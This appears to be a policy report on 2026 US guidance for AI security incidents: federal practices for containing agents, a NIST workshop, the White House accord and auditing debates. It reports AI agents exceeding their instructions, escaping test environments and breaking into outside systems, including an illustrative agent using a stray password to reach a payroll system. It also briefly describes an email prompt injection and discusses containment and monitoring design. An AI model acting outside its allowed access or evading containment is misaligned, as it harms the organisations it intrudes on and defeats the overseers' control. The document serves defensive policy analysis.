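The technology is changing quickly, which is a real obstacle for agents because advice from early 2025 barely covered them. But it doesn't explain well why the predictive AI overlay is late, since that overlay covers the most settled technology of the five.

In June 2026 NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the reasoning behind Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which it said supports a move to continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. If security advice for AI can never be complete, waiting for a complete overlay makes little sense. NIST could publish an imperfect edition and revise it, as it does with the taxonomy.

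Broad input has slowed the Cyber AI Profile, because NIST has to read 1,400 comments and reconcile requests for more detail with requests for less. But the Generative AI Profile also had a large open group, and NIST still met the deadline set by an executive order. NIST set its own dates for the overlays and can miss them without consequence. The Cyber AI Profile also appears to have no outside deadline.

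Policy changes are the weakest explanation for the delays. Both projects published their first papers under the current administration, which has made AI security one of CAISI's tasks. The change of term to "super intelligence" came in September 2026, after both dates for the first overlay had passed. It did give staff a small extra job, since they must now update every unfinished draft. The main exception is the overlay for developers, which relies on AI 800-1, a draft from the previous administration.

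Government agencies can produce guidance faster when they write it themselves. In October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions, before NIST had issued its report on the May workshop about AI incidents.

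## 2026: Federal guidance and a company accord after AI agents broke out of tests

In the summer of 2026, AI agents escaped their test environments and broke into real organisations' systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed cases, according to Johnson. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts four at Anthropic alone by the end of September. Many of the companies' researchers think hundreds or thousands of similar escapes may have happened.

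In response to the break-ins, the White House signed an accord with six companies on 29 September, and three federal agencies published guidance on 16 October. Work on a third document began before the break-ins, with a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May, and it came out in November. Companies face no penalty for ignoring any of the three.

### Ten practices for testing agents

For an engineer, the October guidance is the most useful of the three. NIST, NSA and CISA wrote it within about three months of the break-ins, while NIST's overlays of security controls for AI still have no public draft after more than a year. The agencies wrote it mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Companies that only use such agents may apply it too.

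The agencies introduced the term "control incident" for cases in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator set. An attacker's instructions count as instructions, so when a hidden sentence in an email made the fictional Maple Freight's assistant forward invoices, that was an attack rather than a control incident. CISA's playbook already covers such attacks. The agent in the first section that used a stray password to open the payroll system did cause a control incident, a type of case that CISA's checklist handles badly. The new guidance also covers near-misses, in which an incident was foreseeable or imminent but did not happen.

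Suppose Larch AI, the fictional developer, wants to know how well its new model can hack, so it lets an agent attack a mock company network over a weekend. The examples in the right-hand column are illustrative.

| Stage | Practices | What Larch might do |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design technical controls; 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready | Let the agent reach only four test machines, and rehearse shutting it down |
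| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity; 4. Check and secure the monitors | Raise an alarm if the agent tries to reach a fifth machine, and stage an escape to see whether the alarm works |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence; 6. Contain and shut down the activity | End the test and keep the agent's logs |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | Close the gap, then ask senior managers to approve a restart |
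| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Notify the government; 10. Share information publicly | Call the firm whose server the agent reached, tell the authorities and publish an account |

The first practice contains ten recommendations. Larch should give the agent only the access it needs, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway and, where possible, use computers that it sets up for one test and then discards. It should also restrict the channels through which an agent could copy model weights, and let agents communicate with each other only in ways it intended. The agent's instructions should state the limits of the task, but Larch cannot rely on them alone, because the agencies told developers to expect agents to find and exploit weaknesses frequently. According to Johnson, security experts have said that the companies' test environments that summer lacked proper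 technical controls and outside monitoring tools.

Under the second practice, companies should work with independent external auditors and evaluators. Johnson reports that critics think Anthropic and OpenAI rely too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, and ask why the companies don't use established security firms. METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that developers had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests, because there is too much data for people to read. An outside auditor could check whether those monitors work. Larch itself has less reason to check them thoroughly if a failure would delay its launch.

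Larch also has some freedom to decide how serious an incident is. The agencies told companies to set up their own severity scores, said that some practices might apply only to incidents of a certain severity, and listed severity scoring as a subject for future work. Two developers could therefore respond quite differently to the same kind of incident and both say they had followed the guidance.

The ninth practice, on notifying the government, resembles a legal duty more than the others do. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the May workshop, distinguishes information sharing, a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, from incident reporting, a formal notification to a designated authority. The October practice recommends notification but doesn't require it of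 any US company. The EU's code, by contrast, gives its signatories five days to report the theft of a model. Larch's lawyers might also hesitate to notify the government because the 2015 US law protects companies that share "cyber threat indicators", and a description of the company's own agent's behaviour may not count as one.

### Who helped write the practices, and who uses them

NSA (2026) names no company as a contributor in its announcement. The agencies do not appear to have published a draft for comment, so outsiders cannot compare the final text with an earlier version, as they could with NIST's Generative AI Profile. The agencies have a reasonable excuse, since a two-month comment period would have pushed the guidance into 2027.

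Vendors had a chance to influence the agencies' thinking beforehand, at the May workshop. NIST (2026) lists among the speakers Robert Saul, who runs the incident response team for customers of Amazon Web Services. The slides on information sharing also had a part on the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association. But the workshop took place before the summer's break-ins, so it is poor evidence that companies influenced the advice on containing agents. They may have talked privately with the agencies after July, but the public cannot check whether they did.

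There is also little evidence that organisations have adopted the practices. NSA and the other agencies "strongly encourage" every organisation that uses AI to do so, although the guidance is mainly for developers and testers. A haulage company that has bought an email assistant, for example, would struggle to apply most of the first practice. *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* (2026), by the security vendor Nozomi Networks, matches the company's monitoring products to the practices. It is marketing, and better evidence of the demand the vendor expects than of use by AI developers. As of early December, none of the large developers appears to have announced that it follows all ten practices.

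The guidance is also much better for the company whose agent escapes than for the company the agent breaks into. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that it leaves victims dangerously exposed. Maple Freight, for example, might find an intruder on its server and not know that it is Larch's agent. The agencies do ask developers to give outsiders a way to report such incidents and to coordinate with those affected, but both measures depend on Larch. If Larch's monitors miss the escape, or Larch decides to keep quiet, Maple has to investigate as though an ordinary criminal had broken in.

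Voluntary guidance can still matter in court as evidence of what a careful company would have done. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). The October practices would be weak evidence because they came out after the attack. The older documents they draw on would be stronger. Eight of the ten recommendations under the first practice cite outcomes in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, whose current edition dates from 2024. The recommendation to limit an agent's access, for instance, cites PR.AA-05, the outcome on least privilege described in the previous section. A plaintiff could argue that companies had this advice two years before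 the break-ins, and a developer could reply that NIST had not yet explained how to apply it to agents.

### What the May workshop left for later

The 14 May workshop had a wider subject. Raunak and Cihon (2026) explained to participants in *AI Incident Management* that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, had told NIST to work with the AI and cybersecurity industries so that incident response plans would take account of AI.

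NIST already has a general guide to incident response, SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traced it from a predecessor in 1991 through editions in 2004, 2012 and 2025. He then described the roles AI can play in an incident. It can be the target, which matches the working definition NIST shares with CISA's playbook. It can also deceive people, for an attacker who wants more convincing phishing emails or a defender who sets up a decoy system. AI was the source of the summer's break-ins.

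In the abstract of his talk, Saul described the cycle of preparing, detecting, containing and reviewing in SP 800-61, the existing guide, as proven, but wrote that each phase needs rethinking when the asset under attack is a model, a training pipeline or an agent. He added that organisations were introducing AI faster than they were updating their response plans. Amazon sells cloud services to many of those organisations, so it has an interest in the subject, though the point hardly depends on trusting Amazon.

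NIST published its report, IR 8621, on 2 November. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, so it includes incidents that the October practices leave out. But it mostly records what the participants thought about current practice and its gaps. A company cannot follow it in the way that it could follow a checklist. For the future, NIST named these areas of work:

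- updating its guidelines on incident response, including SP 800-61;
- possible new resources to help model developers prepare;
- monitoring and the collection of evidence;
- sharing information about incidents;
- clarifying who is responsible for what among developers, deployers and users.

The last of these may be the hardest. Suppose Juniper Staffing, the fictional recruiter, uses a scheduling agent that a start-up built on Larch's model. One night the agent cancels 300 job interviews. Larch has records of the model's output, the start-up has the instructions it gave the agent, and Juniper has the calendar. If the start-up deletes its logs after a week, nobody may be able to find out why the agent cancelled the interviews. Contracts could settle who keeps which records and who tells the candidates, but a small recruiter is unlikely to think of this before the first incident.

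NIST's notice included no dates for the work. The last two editions on Nelson's timeline came 13 years apart, which is not encouraging, although the agency has a stronger reason to hurry this time.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and company president Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also make AI models, did not sign. Duball also calls the plan the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The document is two pages long, including a page of signatures.

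Mascellino lists the four layers that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should set up:

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. This includes risks from hacking, biology and chemistry. Its models should not break into technical systems in unintended ways.
2. **An internal team.** Its staff check that the controls and the monitoring work, and that the company fixes the problems they find.
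3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** Someone independent assesses whether the controls work.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company acts on them.

Large companies organise their financial controls in much the same way. The fourth layer is probably the most valuable, because it lets bad news bypass the executives who want to launch a product. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (recounted in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Under the accord, an independent committee should hear such warnings, though it could still agree with the executives.

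The accord and the October practices partly complement each other. Named companies made a promise in the accord, but it hardly describes the controls. The agencies described controls in the October practices, which no named company has promised to apply. A signatory could use the agencies' ten recommendations on technical controls to fill the first layer, though the accord doesn't require it to.

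Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no legal requirements and no one enforces it. The signatories agreed that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could produce guidance much like a working group's, but only vendors would take part and no agency would record the discussions.

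Trump's AI adviser David Sacks argued that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, according to Basu. The accord also has more concrete points in its favor. The companies agreed on it in days, while a law would have taken months or years. It commits direct competitors to the same four layers, which makes it a little easier for each to spend money on safety. The companies also know their own test environments better than any agency does. Huang said that safety is how companies earn trust, and a developer whose agents keep breaking into other people's systems will presumably lose customers. Amodei, who has argued for slowing AI development, signed but called the accord only "a start".

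In a Reuters/Ipsos poll taken shortly before the signing, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The newspaper also reports that people who run or invest in AI companies gave some of the biggest personal donations that MAGA Inc., a political committee aligned with Trump, received in 2025, including $25 million from Brockman and his wife. The donations give critics a reason to suspect that the companies bought light terms, but the terms are weak evidence of this because Trump had opposed new AI safety rules anyway.

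### Who may audit

The third layer has a gap that Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls a giant loophole. The accord calls for independent assessments without defining who is qualified to make them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Larch could hire the consultants who designed its controls, have them check only the login system and announce that an outsider had approved its safeguards. It would have kept the same promise as a rival that paid for a six-month examination by people who had no other business with the company.

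Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited assessments of AI, and would gain from rules that required accreditation, but her examples are still hard to dismiss. She wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent checks on the quality of the work. She also wants reports to state what the assessors left out, so that customers don't mistake a narrow finding for a general endorsement. She warns that an expensive process would shut out small developers.

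Desai's article also helps address the complaint about METR and Redwood Research. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might use them, while assurance firms know how to examine a company's controls and evidence. Desai thinks both are necessary, but that neither is automatically qualified to do the whole job. She points to a joint offering by the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC, which combines a standard examination of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Unlike the EU's code, the accord does not cover what a company should do if it cannot find a suitable assessor.

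### How companies kept an earlier promise

Starting in July 2023, 16 companies had made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the Biden White House, including one to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect unreleased model weights. Five of the accord's six signatories, all but xAI, were among those companies.

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. OpenAI came first with 83%, and the average was only a little over half. The average score for model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

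A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would score the same as one that doesn't protect them at all. Companies have good reason not to describe their defences in detail, since that would help a thief. But they can publish useful evidence without revealing much, for example that an outside firm spent three weeks trying to copy a decoy file and failed. The study recommends that companies disclose how they keep their commitments, in a form that others can verify.

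The accord has the same weakness as the 2023 commitments. Its auditors report to the company's board, so a signatory can keep its promise without publishing anything. California's SB 53 could change this. If a signatory copied the accord's four layers into the framework the law requires it to publish, its moral promise would become enforceable, so its lawyers will probably advise against copying them word for word.

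### A regulator on paper

In July 2026 the administration had been considering a stronger measure, an independent regulator that would vet the safety of AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The proposal was patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that most American stockbrokers have to join. FINRA writes rules for its members, inspects them and can fine or expel them, under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency. A similar body for AI would add inspections and penalties, which the accord lacks, while leaving much of the rule-writing to people who know the industry.

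Supporters and critics disagreed mainly about who should control the body. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, whose authors include Elham Tabassi, first author of NIST's 2019 draft taxonomy of attacks, argued in July that the body's design would determine whether it worked. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, wrote that AI companies already had internal safety systems and needed independent standards and audits, without a regulator under White House control. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader*, drew the opposite lesson from finance, that an industry's own body can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

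The two positions are closer than they look. FINRA works because brokers cannot leave it and keep trading, and because a public agency can overrule it. An AI body with voluntary membership would have neither advantage, so a developer that disliked an inspector's findings could leave.

Officials circulated a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation for the makers of the most advanced models, but the order stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. On the day of the accord, Trump said he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but named no members. As of early December 2026, neither the organisation nor the board appears to exist.

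Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October, five days after the executive order that gave AI its new official name. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reports that its job is to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, civil society groups and the operators of essential services. CISA, which has spent years building relationships with those operators, had no visible part in it. Experts told Geller in November that the task force could have trouble working with the operators without CISA.

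CISA's omission is odd, because its name was on the October practices less than two weeks after the announcement. A water company that gets a call from the task force about a rogue agent will want to know whom to call at night, and its existing contacts are at CISA. The task force also wants essential services to report more AI-powered attacks, and CISA already runs an incident-reporting channel.
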